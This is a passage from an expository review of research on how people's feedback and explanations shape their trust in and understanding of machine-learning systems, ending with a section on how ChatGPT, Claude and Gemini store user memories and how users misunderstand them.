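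$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(\text{choice}_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the person's choices under a Bradley-Terry model, and the second penalises large weights. The third pulls the weights towards $\bar\theta$, the weights implied by the person's edits, and $\mu$ sets how strongly it does so. If $\mu$ is zero, the edits have no effect. The users saw the statements but not $\mu$, so they could not tell how much their edits affected the result.

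To measure the benefit of editing, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared two models of each person, one fitted to the person's choices alone and one fitted to both the choices and the edits. They tested how well each model predicted a choice not used to fit it. They also showed participants each model's summary of their preferences and asked which summary they preferred. A positive number in the last column means that participants, on average, preferred the summary that used their edits.

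| | Change in accuracy from editing (percentage points) | Preference for the edited summary (six-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, approve or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, approve or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Editing improved the predictions in three of the four cases. In the fourth, films with the option to approve or remove, the predictions got 0.7 points worse, a drop indistinguishable from no change. These participants still clearly preferred the summary that used their edits, by a margin more than twice that of participants who edited in the same way for dilemmas. They also rated that summary's predictions as more accurate when the two models disagreed.

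The table probably understates the gap between how much people liked a summary and how much it improved predictions of their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the accuracy figures using values of $\mu$ chosen after the experiment because those values worked well on other participants. The summaries people saw came from models with a fixed and often stronger pull towards the edits. With those settings, editing raised accuracy on films by 0.1 points in one version and 0.5 in the other, and neither gain was statistically significant. So on films, people preferred summaries from models that were no better, or barely better, at predicting their choices.

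One possible reason is that people recognised their own words in the edited summary, which reflected the statements about themselves they had just spent 20 rounds approving. Another is that the summary described their taste better, but taste is a poor guide to which film someone wants to watch right now. A person who loves emotional depth may still pick a comedy on a given night. Editing may also have come too late to help. In both experiments it improved predictions most after the first few choices, and the advantage shrank as the choices accumulated. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the first would be a concern for anyone who judges such an interface by how much its users like it.

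The method also covers less than EluciDebug's list of words. The ten qualities captured about 15% of the variation between films, as the large model represented them, and a similar share for dilemmas. For replies written by language models, 15 qualities captured only 6%, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test those with people. A summary can therefore describe the small model of a person's preferences accurately and fairly completely, yet leave out most of the ways two replies differ.

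### Explanations that satisfy without informing

Explanations can please people even if they contain no information. Researchers call these placebic explanations. The idea goes back to an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said it was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

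Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and didn't like salad. One group received no explanations. Another received empty ones, for example that the app needed her details because they were necessary for the algorithm. The third received informative ones, which covered calories, nutritional values and the app's level of certainty. Eight people in the group with empty explanations felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the group with informative explanations and two in the group with none.

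The explanations also seemed to affect what people did. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four of the ten people in each group with explanations chose it despite the mother's dislike, and nobody without an explanation did. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so the app had no algorithm to understand. These results are tentative because the groups were very small and all the participants had a background in information technology. But if people with that background can feel they understand an app that has no algorithm, the feeling is poor evidence of understanding.

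Larger experiments have compared satisfaction with performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the age at which someone should claim US Social Security benefits, then took a test without help. Those given informative explanations made smaller errors in the test than those given empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations.

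The same researchers ran a similar study on chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). Some participants received empty explanations, such as that the recommended move was the most advantageous, and others received informative ones, such as that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. The average score of people given empty explanations fell by 21% between practice, when the program recommended moves, and the test, when it didn't. The average score of people given informative explanations rose by 2%. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between these groups, and people given no explanation were just as satisfied. Both studies used explanations to teach people a task, so they are only indirect evidence of whether people understand what a system has learned from their feedback.

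Other evidence is also mixed. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) showed people an AI system's predictions and asked them to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the system when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. People may be harder to fool when they have opinions of their own, as many do about Eurovision songs. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), which used language models in place of human judges, fluent explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence without making judgements more accurate. This effect came more from the presence of text than from its content, but it may not carry over to people.

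A control can also be a placebo. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when they had a setting to adjust it, whether or not the setting did anything. Similarly, people in the film experiment edited a model and preferred a summary that used their edits. Those edits did change the model, so they were not strictly a placebo, but the participants had little way of knowing whether they had improved it.

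An informal tone can make an explanation appealing even if it doesn't help users predict what the system will do. Stumpf and colleagues tested one type of explanation that compared a message with an earlier one and began with "Wow!", though they hadn't meant to study the effect of tone. Several students enjoyed the informality, and one liked how excited the computer seemed about its decision. Three of the 13 students preferred this type to the others, but only four could use it to predict where the software would put a new message. Nearly all of them could do so with explanations based on rules or keywords.

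People also overestimate how well they understand ordinary things. Many feel they know how a zip or a flush toilet works until they have to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Shymanski and colleagues report that Michael Chromik and colleagues found something similar with AI systems. After reading explanations of individual decisions, participants overestimated how well they understood the system, especially if they knew little about the subject. They lowered their ratings after taking a test of their understanding. An interface could therefore ask users to predict a few of the system's decisions before asking whether they are happy with the summary. A wrong prediction would show them that they had missed something, which a well-written summary might hide.

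### Whether users need to understand

People may not need to understand what a system learned if they can still get it to do what they want. The experiments give this some support. In the EluciDebug study, the group that could only label messages understood the program less well, but its labels produced the best classifiers once the program could use every word. People who chose a level for each inferred preference also improved a model's predictions without ever seeing its 4,096 numbers.

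The link between understanding and control was also weak. Across all 77 participants in the EluciDebug study, the correlation between participants' understanding scores and the accuracy of their classifiers was 0.28, so one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Even this may exaggerate the link, because the editing group scored higher on both measures, and combining the groups would produce some correlation even if understanding made no difference. Kulesza and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who understood a music recommender better were better at controlling it, but human instructors had taught them how it worked.

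So people can often improve a system without understanding it much, if they see its mistakes and have the patience to correct enough of them. Sorting email by sport meets both conditions. A misfiled message is easy to spot and does little harm, and later messages will look much like earlier ones. The objection is weaker when mistakes are rare, or when a new case differs from those the user has corrected. The user then has to decide whether to rely on the system before seeing what it does, and a good record on earlier cases may not help. None of the experiments with these interfaces asked people to predict how a system they had trained themselves would treat such a case.

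The editing group's higher score is also meaningful even though they may have read the answers from a panel, because in daily use the panel would still be there and they wouldn't need to remember what it shows. But users can still look in the wrong place for the cause of a mistake. Suppose an EluciDebug user has 40 messages in her hockey folder and 7 in her baseball folder. This imbalance alone multiplies the odds of hockey for every new message by almost 6, nearly as much as the word "goalie" did after she dragged its bar. If ambiguous messages about baseball keep landing in the hockey folder, she may keep adjusting words when labelling a few more baseball messages would help more.

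## How giving feedback changes trust

Someone who has spent an hour correcting a system has looked closely at many of its outputs, which should help her decide how much to rely on it. But the effort also gives her a stake in the result. She might remember the system mainly for the mistakes she had to fix, or assume that her work improved it.

### Measuring trust

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people what percentage of a system's outputs were correct, then subtract the true percentage from their estimate. If a face detector handled 24 of 30 photos correctly (80%) and a user estimates 70%, her estimate is 10 percentage points too low. The mental model discrepancy applies the same subtraction to what a system has learned.

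Researchers also measure trust with questionnaires. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked people to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. Researchers can use these scores to compare trust between groups, but they can't tell whether a person who gives 5 out of 7 to a system that is right 80% of the time trusts it too much or too little, because there is no correct score for that accuracy.

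A third measure is behaviour, such as how often people accept a wrong output. This comes closest to measuring the harm of too much trust. Too little trust can also be harmful. Honeycutt and colleagues cite train operators who disabled automatic alarms out of distrust, after which accidents increased.

### Correcting a face detector

In their 2020 experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photos, with boxes around the faces that a detector had supposedly found. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand, and in 18 of the 90 photos they left out a face or boxed something that wasn't one. The detector's apparent accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

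Every participant said whether the detector had got each photo right. About half also corrected its mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the detector would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly learned. They told the others only that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected the detector gave lower accuracy estimates and lower trust ratings than people who made no corrections, whether or not the detector improved. The differences were small. Making corrections accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in how far people's estimates were off, and about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The researchers had expected people who made corrections to trust the detector more than the others did if it improved, and less if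 it didn't, because studies of human teams had found that people trust a leader more if he considers their input, and less if he asks for it and then ignores it.

Participants noticed which way the detector was changing. Those who saw it improve rated the change much more positively than those who saw it stay the same or get worse. Correcting the detector lowered people's opinion of it but had no significant effect on how they rated the change, so it did not clearly affect their ability to detect a trend.

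Honeycutt and colleagues later described the people who made corrections as underestimating the detector. Their test compared the two groups' estimates with each other and not with the true figure, so it does not show whether the lower estimate was less accurate. The people who redrew boxes were also the ones who believed that the detector was learning from them, so the experiment does not separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of that belief.

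### Separating the correction from the promise

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the two in the first of three new experiments, which used the same kind of photos and had 107 participants in four groups. Two groups corrected the boxes, and two only marked each photo as right or wrong. Within each pair, the researchers told one group that the detector was updating between rounds and the other only that their answers would go to researchers for quality control. The detector's accuracy was actually 80% in every round, regardless of the feedback. Two of the four groups were people from the 2020 experiment, so this one extended the earlier work rather than independently repeating it.

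In the abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues write that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. The results of the new experiment do not support this. People who corrected boxes did not differ significantly in their trust ratings from people who only marked photos right or wrong. Nor did they differ significantly in their accuracy estimates, where the reported p-value was 0.050. (By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time.)

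Making corrections had one statistically significant effect. At the end, people who had corrected boxes perceived a greater decline in the detector than the others did. This result barely passed the significance threshold and the result for accuracy estimates barely missed it, so the evidence for the two is almost equally strong. The researchers also tested two factors on three measures, and six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time even if neither factor had any effect.

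The pattern also differs from the 2020 results, in which corrections affected accuracy estimates and trust but not the perceived change. Together, the experiments suggest that correcting obvious mistakes may slightly lower people's opinion of a system, but which opinion is affected varies between experiments.

Telling people that the detector was updating had no significant effect on any measure. But on average they agreed only slightly that the system correctly used their feedback, rating this 4.71 out of 7, where 4 is neutral. The claim might have had more effect if they had believed it more firmly.

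### Improvement that did not happen

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper replaced photos with textbook passages. A simple classifier labelled each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that most affected its decision. The researchers gave it visible flaws by reversing its evidence for three words, so that it treated "hardware", for example, as a sign of history. Its accuracy was again 80% in every round, this time with 15 passages per round.

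One group of participants gave no feedback and believed they were checking quality for human researchers. Another corrected the subject labels and rated how relevant the five words were. A third did the same and also replaced the words with their own choices. The researchers told both feedback groups that the system would update between rounds, but it did not.

Honeycutt and colleagues wanted a task with more room for opinion than locating a face in a photo, and people can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history. They expected that choosing the words would feel more like teaching the system to think as the user does than like fixing a faulty machine.

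| | Faces | Textbook passages, fixed order | Textbook passages, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 computing students |
| True accuracy in each round | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Effect of the type of feedback on estimated accuracy | not significant (p = 0.050) | not significant (p = 0.39) | not significant (p = 0.42) |
| Effect of the type of feedback on trust | not significant | not significant (p = 0.43) | not significant (p = 0.23) |
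| Estimated accuracy from first round to last | fell | rose | rose |
| Variation in estimates associated with the round | 2% | 17% | 4.5% |

People's estimates rose over the three rounds in both text experiments, although the classifier never changed. Honeycutt and colleagues varied the order of the passages in the second experiment to check whether the order had caused the rise in the first. Estimates still rose, so the order can't be the whole explanation. But the effect was much smaller, which suggests that the order, or the different kind of participant, had contributed to the first result.

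The rise may mean that people became more confident in the classifier, not that they thought it was improving. After each round, the researchers asked how likely the classifier was to label a passage correctly. Someone who said 65% after the first round and 75% after the third might have thought its accuracy was constant and raised her estimate of it, which would also have brought her closer to the true figure. The computing students did rate the highlighted words as more relevant by the last round, but that fits either explanation.

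### Testing the explanations

Honeycutt and colleagues explain the results for faces by what people remember. Correcting the detector takes more effort than agreeing with it, so users remember its mistakes better than its successes. Suppose the detector is right about 24 photos and wrong about 6, and a user later remembers all 6 mistakes but only 18 of the successes. Judging from memory, she would estimate its accuracy at 18 out of 24, or 75%, when it was actually 80%.

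This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. It fits the 2020 result, since people who redrew boxes would remember the mistakes whether or not the detector improved. But in the 2026 experiment, estimates fell over the rounds in all groups, including those who had redrawn nothing. No one tested what participants remembered. People might also have rated the detector lower because redrawing boxes was tedious.

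For the text experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people who give feedback on a matter of opinion feel they are bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking. If that feeling caused the rise in estimates, the rise should have been larger among people who chose their own words than among people who gave no feedback, but it was not significantly larger in either experiment. People who believed their answers were going to human researchers also raised their estimates, so the feeling of having shaped the classifier can't explain the rise.

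They also suggest that participants gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning, and this explanation fits better. All participants saw and rated the highlighted words, whether or not they could change them. Someone who sees that the classifier chose "history" because of the words "empire" and "treaty" may find it more sensible, and may also be more forgiving of its next mistake. A box around a lamp post doesn't explain the system's choice, so it gives people no similar reason to forgive a mistake.

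This would mean that the difference between faces and text came from the explanations rather than from how subjective each task was. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which was responsible, because they never varied subjectivity within one experiment. The text task was also less subjective than it sounds, because only the choice of words was open to opinion. The subject of each passage had a correct answer, and people were estimating how accurately the system identified it.

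Some evidence from other research suggests that people see results as better when they can control a matter of taste. Honeycutt and colleagues describe a study of a program that recommended academic papers, in which users who could adjust how it weighted its sources judged the same recommendations more relevant. They also warn that when systems actually update, studies often can't separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of getting a better system.

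### Expecting a model to correct itself

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations and feedback separately. Participants evaluated a model that sorted a boss's emails into hockey and baseball, the same task as in the EluciDebug study. Each participant saw 20 emails, either with the model's decisions alone or also with the three words that had most influenced each decision. Within each group, some people gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed the label, and some listed three words that the model should use. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the model would learn from it after the 20 emails.

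The experiment had two runs, with 180 people in each. The first used a model that was right about 76% of the time, and the second used one that was right about 94% of the time.

With the weaker model, people who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted the model more than people who couldn't. Explanations had the opposite effect, apparently because they exposed how poor the model's reasons were. People who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback were the least satisfied.

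This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that correcting objective mistakes lowers trust. Whether an email is about hockey or baseball is about as objective as whether a photo contains a face, yet people who corrected the email labels trusted the model more. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model to sort their boss's emails, which is a question about the future, and these people expected the model to have learned from their corrections by then. Honeycutt and colleagues asked about the system's performance in general, after three rounds in which it had made many mistakes.

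The two measures of trust also gave opposite results. People who suggested words for the weaker model trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but agreed less that it could tell hockey from baseball. They seem to have had a lower opinion of the model's current ability but higher expectations for what it would become. A researcher who asked only one of the two questions would have concluded that feedback raised trust or that it lowered it, depending on the question.

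With the stronger model, feedback had no clear overall effect on trust. People who had to suggest words without seeing the model's own words trusted the model less than people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback.

Smith-Renner and colleagues also asked participants to predict how the model would now label an email it had mislabeled earlier. With the weaker model, 82% of those who had given feedback thought it would get the email right. So did 53% of those who had given none, although the model had nothing to learn from. One participant explained that "these programs get better as they function". Only 13% of those who gave no feedback said that the model would stay the same because it had received none.

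Among people who gave no feedback, 43% of those who saw explanations expected the correction, compared with 63% of those who did not, though each group had only about 30 people. These results do not support the researchers' suspicion that a model that shows its reasons would seem capable of reflecting on its mistakes.

After the experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each person's feedback to the model to see how much it would have helped:

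| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Average gain from corrected labels (percentage points) | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Average gain from suggested words (percentage points) | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Expected change, all participants (1 = much worse, 7 = much better) | 5.2 | 5.0 |

People expected almost the same improvement from both models, but feedback helped the weaker one far more. Their expectations seem to have depended little on how much the model still had to learn, although the rating scale is vague and the averages include people who gave no feedback. However, they rated suggesting words as more helpful than giving no feedback, and suggested words did produce the largest gains.

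### Being allowed to adjust

A separate line of research asks whether people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well American high school students had done on a maths test, given nine facts about each student. The participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, and earned more if the predictions were accurate. They knew that the model was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. (A student at the 60th percentile did better than 60% of those who took the test.)

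When people had to take the model's predictions as they were, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. In a second study with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered:

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
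| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Adjusting a prediction by one or two percentiles makes little difference when it is typically off by 17.5. People therefore seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct the model's errors.

In a third study, some people had to submit the model's predictions unchanged in a first round, while others could adjust them. Afterwards, those who had been able to adjust the predictions had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, and 30% of them chose to use it without any changes, compared with 12% of the other group. However, the other group had made no predictions of their own, so they had not found out how badly they would do. That may be why they still preferred their own judgment.

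Other researchers have repeated the main result with a different task. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict demand for rental bikes. Among those who had to decide whether to use a model, 74% chose it if they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, compared with 51% if they couldn't. Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and four other inputs, but this made no significant difference to their choice (64% chose the model with the graphs and 60% without them).

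In all of these experiments, people changed the model's answers but the model learned nothing, whereas feedback changes how a system behaves later. Cheng, in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, came closer to training by letting people choose how to build the model. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing the inputs did not, and combining control over training with control over the results had no additional benefit. The study only partly confirmed the earlier findings on adjustable predictions.

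People who are more willing to use a model may predict better, since most people predict worse than the model does, but they don't necessarily know when it is wrong. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people working on the same student predictions chose between predictions from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the predictions unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could change them, they chose it 73% of the time and were more confident in the predictions they submitted.

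Being able to change the algorithm's predictions raised participants' confidence but made the predictions slightly less accurate, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of the predictions with the largest errors, compared with 64% of the rest, and made smaller changes to the worst ones. The task partly explains this. Participants had the same nine facts as the algorithm and never learned the students' real scores, so a student who did unexpectedly well or badly would be hard for either to predict.

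### Feedback about taste

Much of the feedback people give an assistant is a matter of taste, such as a request for shorter or less cheerful replies. Only the user can judge whether she likes a reply, so there is no true accuracy to compare her opinion with. But she can still be wrong about whether the replies have changed and whether her feedback caused the change.

The experiments suggest that this kind of error is likely. People's estimates of a text classifier rose even though it never changed, and about half of those who had taught an email model nothing expected it to correct its mistake. A user's impression that an assistant is getting to know her is therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything from her. A better test would be to show her pairs of replies, one written using her feedback and one without it, and ask which she prefers without telling her which is which. If she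 picks the adapted reply about half the time, the feedback has made no difference she can detect.

A more serious risk is that a user who is pleased with an assistant's style will also trust its facts. Suppose she has taught it to write travel plans the way she likes, and then asks whether she needs a visa. Her feedback did not make its answers about visas more accurate, but she may check this one less carefully than she would have before giving the feedback. None of these experiments tested this. The closest evidence comes from Biswas and colleagues, who found that people carried their expectations of an assistant from one task to another even when its accuracy on the two was unrelated.

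People also correct assistants' factual errors, such as a wrong date. The face detector experiments suggest that this might slightly lower their opinion of the assistant, but participants in those experiments had to check every item, in sessions that averaged less than 15 minutes. Users of an assistant choose when to comment, and may do so mainly when a reply has annoyed them. In that case, a low opinion could lead to the feedback as much as result from it.

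In the research on adjustable predictions, even a trivial amount of control made people much more willing to use a model. A setting for tone or length could have the same effect on an assistant's users, who might then ask it more questions of every kind, including those where the setting does nothing to improve accuracy.

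## What personal assistants remember and what their users believe

A user tells her assistant on Monday that she is vegetarian. On Friday, in a new conversation, it suggests a lentil curry. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can do this by adding stored text about her to the model's input. She sees only the suggestion, so she has to guess how the information carried over.

### From a remark to a changed reply

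ChatGPT can store a note about a user's remark by calling a separate program, much as it calls other programs to draw pictures or search files. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found traces of these calls in data that users had exported from their accounts. The model sends a sentence about the user to a tool named "bio", which saves it and confirms the update.

An assistant can save information when the user asks or on its own. Claude does both during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In Gemini, a user can type "Always give me vegetarian recipes", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, and the app stores the instruction. Gemini also draws "personalised insights" from past chats without being asked, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

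The companies differ in how their assistants handle sensitive information. By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores some details, including government ID numbers and immigration status. So a user who mentions her kidney disease to Claude will probably have to mention it again next week, unless she has turned on a setting for sensitive topics. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it, and Google says that Gemini may use such information to personalise replies.

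The assistant also has to condense what it keeps. ChatGPT's older memory is a list of separate items, while its newer one continually updates a broader summary. Claude has gone roughly the other way, from combining a user's chats into one summary every 24 hours to saving individual topics during the conversation. If a user tells Claude that a deadline has moved, she can now expect it to take the change into account in the next chat, whereas before she might have had to wait a day.

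When a user writes a new message, the software selects what to add to it. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when stored context is likely to help. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. A question about tax from the same person would probably not bring up the Thai food. Claude can search old chats with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The model then processes the passages together with the new message, as if the user had typed both.

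None of this has to change the model's weights, which stay fixed during ordinary use (*Six misconceptions about large language models*, 2026). The sentence "She is vegetarian" stays in storage all week and is in the model's input for a few seconds on Friday.

If the assistant suggests steak instead, any of these steps could have failed. The assistant may never have saved the remark, a later summary may have dropped it, or the software may not have selected it for this question. The model may have received the note and not used it. All four failures look the same to the user, but each needs a different remedy. Repeating "I'm vegetarian" helps if the assistant never saved the remark, but does little if the note was saved and the software doesn't select it.

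Many people use an assistant's memory without ever having chosen to. Anthropic turns memory on by default for personal accounts. Google did the same when it extended Gemini's use of past chats to everyone in Canada, according to its page *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. 9to5Google reported in *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) that the feature began reaching free users around the world in February 2026.

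### Four pictures of memory

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought an assistant remembered them, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. They found four different ideas of how this memory worked.

Some participants thought that memory lasts only as long as the conversation. One said it exists "in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". People who believe this open a new chat when the assistant gets stuck on a bad instruction. That often works, because the new chat starts without the old messages, and each success seems to confirm the belief. One participant, a designer, complained that a model kept revising code to fit the first requirement it was given, and solved the problem by starting "a completely new environment". A new chat would not have been enough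 if the assistant had saved that requirement as a memory, because saved memories carry over into new chats.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with this view will also disclose more, because they expect the assistant to forget everything when they close the window. The study did not measure this, but disclosing more would be reasonable if the belief were true. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer what these users want in temporary or incognito chats, which add nothing to memory. In ChatGPT, however, a temporary chat can still draw on existing memories unless the user chooses otherwise before it starts.

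Other participants thought that an assistant remembers by being trained on users' chats. One imagined the company relabelling past chats and feeding them back into the model, and worried that this had been happening "from the very beginning". On this view, anything a person says could end up in the model and might come out in a conversation with a stranger, so it makes sense to withhold even facts that would improve the answers. Participants did withhold things such as unpublished papers and bank details, but Zhang and colleagues don't link each person's caution to how that person thought memory worked.

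The worry has some basis, since OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. But memory and training are separate processes, and a user who confuses them might turn memory off and think she has also opted out of training, which ChatGPT controls with a separate setting on another page. She might also leave an embarrassing entry in memory because she assumes the model has already learned from it.

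A third group, often people with some technical background, thought the assistant actively processes what they tell it. One software engineering student described a system that analyses the conversation, extracts the points it needs and puts them in a separate "memory". This is close to how ChatGPT works. Another participant thought each new question includes all the earlier dialogue, which is fairly accurate within a single chat but not between chats.

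Understanding how memory worked didn't put people at ease. The student who understood it most accurately doubted that deleting a memory on the screen would remove it from the company's database. Someone else, who correctly described memory as a summary, didn't want it and preferred each task to be independent. Users can also know that an assistant writes summaries without knowing what is in them.

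Several participants said they didn't know how memory worked, and one wasn't sure the assistant had any. An AI researcher among them had never used the feature. Users who know they don't understand memory have no obvious course except to leave it as it is. One participant had done that, turning memory on and never opening the page for managing it. Entries then build up without anyone checking them.

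Some of these beliefs may have been right about other products. Most participants used several assistants, including Kimi and Doubao, and Zhang and colleagues noticed that participants confused different kinds of memory. Some of their complaints are also out of date. One participant said that the system never showed which memory it had used, but ChatGPT now lists some of its sources under a reply. Another wanted something like a browser's incognito window.

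### What ChatGPT wrote down

Dash and colleagues examined ChatGPT's memory entries directly, using records that 80 regular users had requested under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and donated. Each user had had at least 100 conversations. The records contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users.

ChatGPT had created 96% of the memory entries without a request. Dash and colleagues searched the user's messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found one in only 84 cases. The search probably missed some requests, such as "From now on, call me Sam", which contains none of the listed phrases. The phrases are also all in English, but most of the participants lived in Europe, so an entry requested in German or Italian might have been counted as unrequested. Still, the search would have to have missed a very large number of requests to change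 the conclusion that ChatGPT created most entries without being asked.

One OpenAI help page describes saved memories as details that the user has "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", while another adds that ChatGPT may save useful context by itself. A user who had read only the first page would expect to recognise everything on her list of saved memories, but most of it would be new to her. Only 25 participants had ever asked ChatGPT to update its memory.

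About half of the entries (52%) contained what Dash and colleagues call psychological information, which is a broad category. Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded desires, which include preferences and goals, so "prefers short replies" would presumably count. Only 14% recorded emotions. A few entries resembled a therapist's notes, such as one recording that the user had been lonely despite having friends and family. GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on a sample.

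Counts of sensitive information vary much more. Dash and colleagues found data that the GDPR specially protects in 7% of entries, and 61% of those entries, or about 4% of the total, included health data. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), another study of exported ChatGPT data, found health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, compared with 21% of conversation logs. The tenfold difference between the two studies' figures for memory entries is too large to come from changes in ChatGPT alone, and probably reflects different users and different definitions of a health disclosure.

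### What "84% grounded" means

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories were "directly grounded in user context", and conclude that the memories represent the conversations faithfully. The 84% is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, so it doesn't measure how many entries are true.

A wrong entry can have high word overlap with the user's message. If a user writes, "My sister is allergic to nuts, so what can I bake for her?", and the assistant saves "User is allergic to nuts", four of the entry's five words appear in the message, for a score of 80%. Overlap can also be low when an entry is right. If a user writes "I don't eat meat" and the assistant saves "User is vegetarian", the score is zero.

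The score also depends on how much text the researchers searched:

| Text compared with the entry | Average share of the entry's words found there |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered the entry | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the same conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus memories from all past conversations | 84% |

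A longer text contains more words, so some of the rise would happen even if the extra text were unrelated to the entry. The last two rows also include ChatGPT's own earlier memories, so if it recorded the nut allergy wrongly and then repeated the error, the repetition would count as well grounded.

As a second, more informative measure, Dash and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups total roughly 185 entries, or nearly three for each person who had any entries. Some of these may be accurate, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. In one case, ChatGPT recorded a user's name that wasn't in the message, but the user had attached a file.

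In one of the weakly supported entries, ChatGPT turned a request into a fact about the user. The user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a good guess, but the request fits equally well with choosing a present or making a playlist for someone else's party.

Even a perfect score from the judge would show only that the entries matched the conversations. An entry can match a conversation and still be wrong about the user, because people ask questions on behalf of friends, write fiction, and change jobs. "User is preparing for a job interview" may accurately record what a user said in March but be out of date by June. Dash and colleagues did not ask the participants whether the entries were true of them or check what the assistant had failed to record.

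### Showing people what a model can infer

An assistant can also draw conclusions that nobody typed. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, separate these from memories. Their example is a woman who asks for help with a sick-leave note, says that she has woken up with a fever again, and adds that she can still send some work to a client tonight. Those are facts she has given. That she may have a continuing health problem, or feels pressure to work while ill, is an inference. (The line is blurry in practice, given that 14% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory were themselves inferred.)

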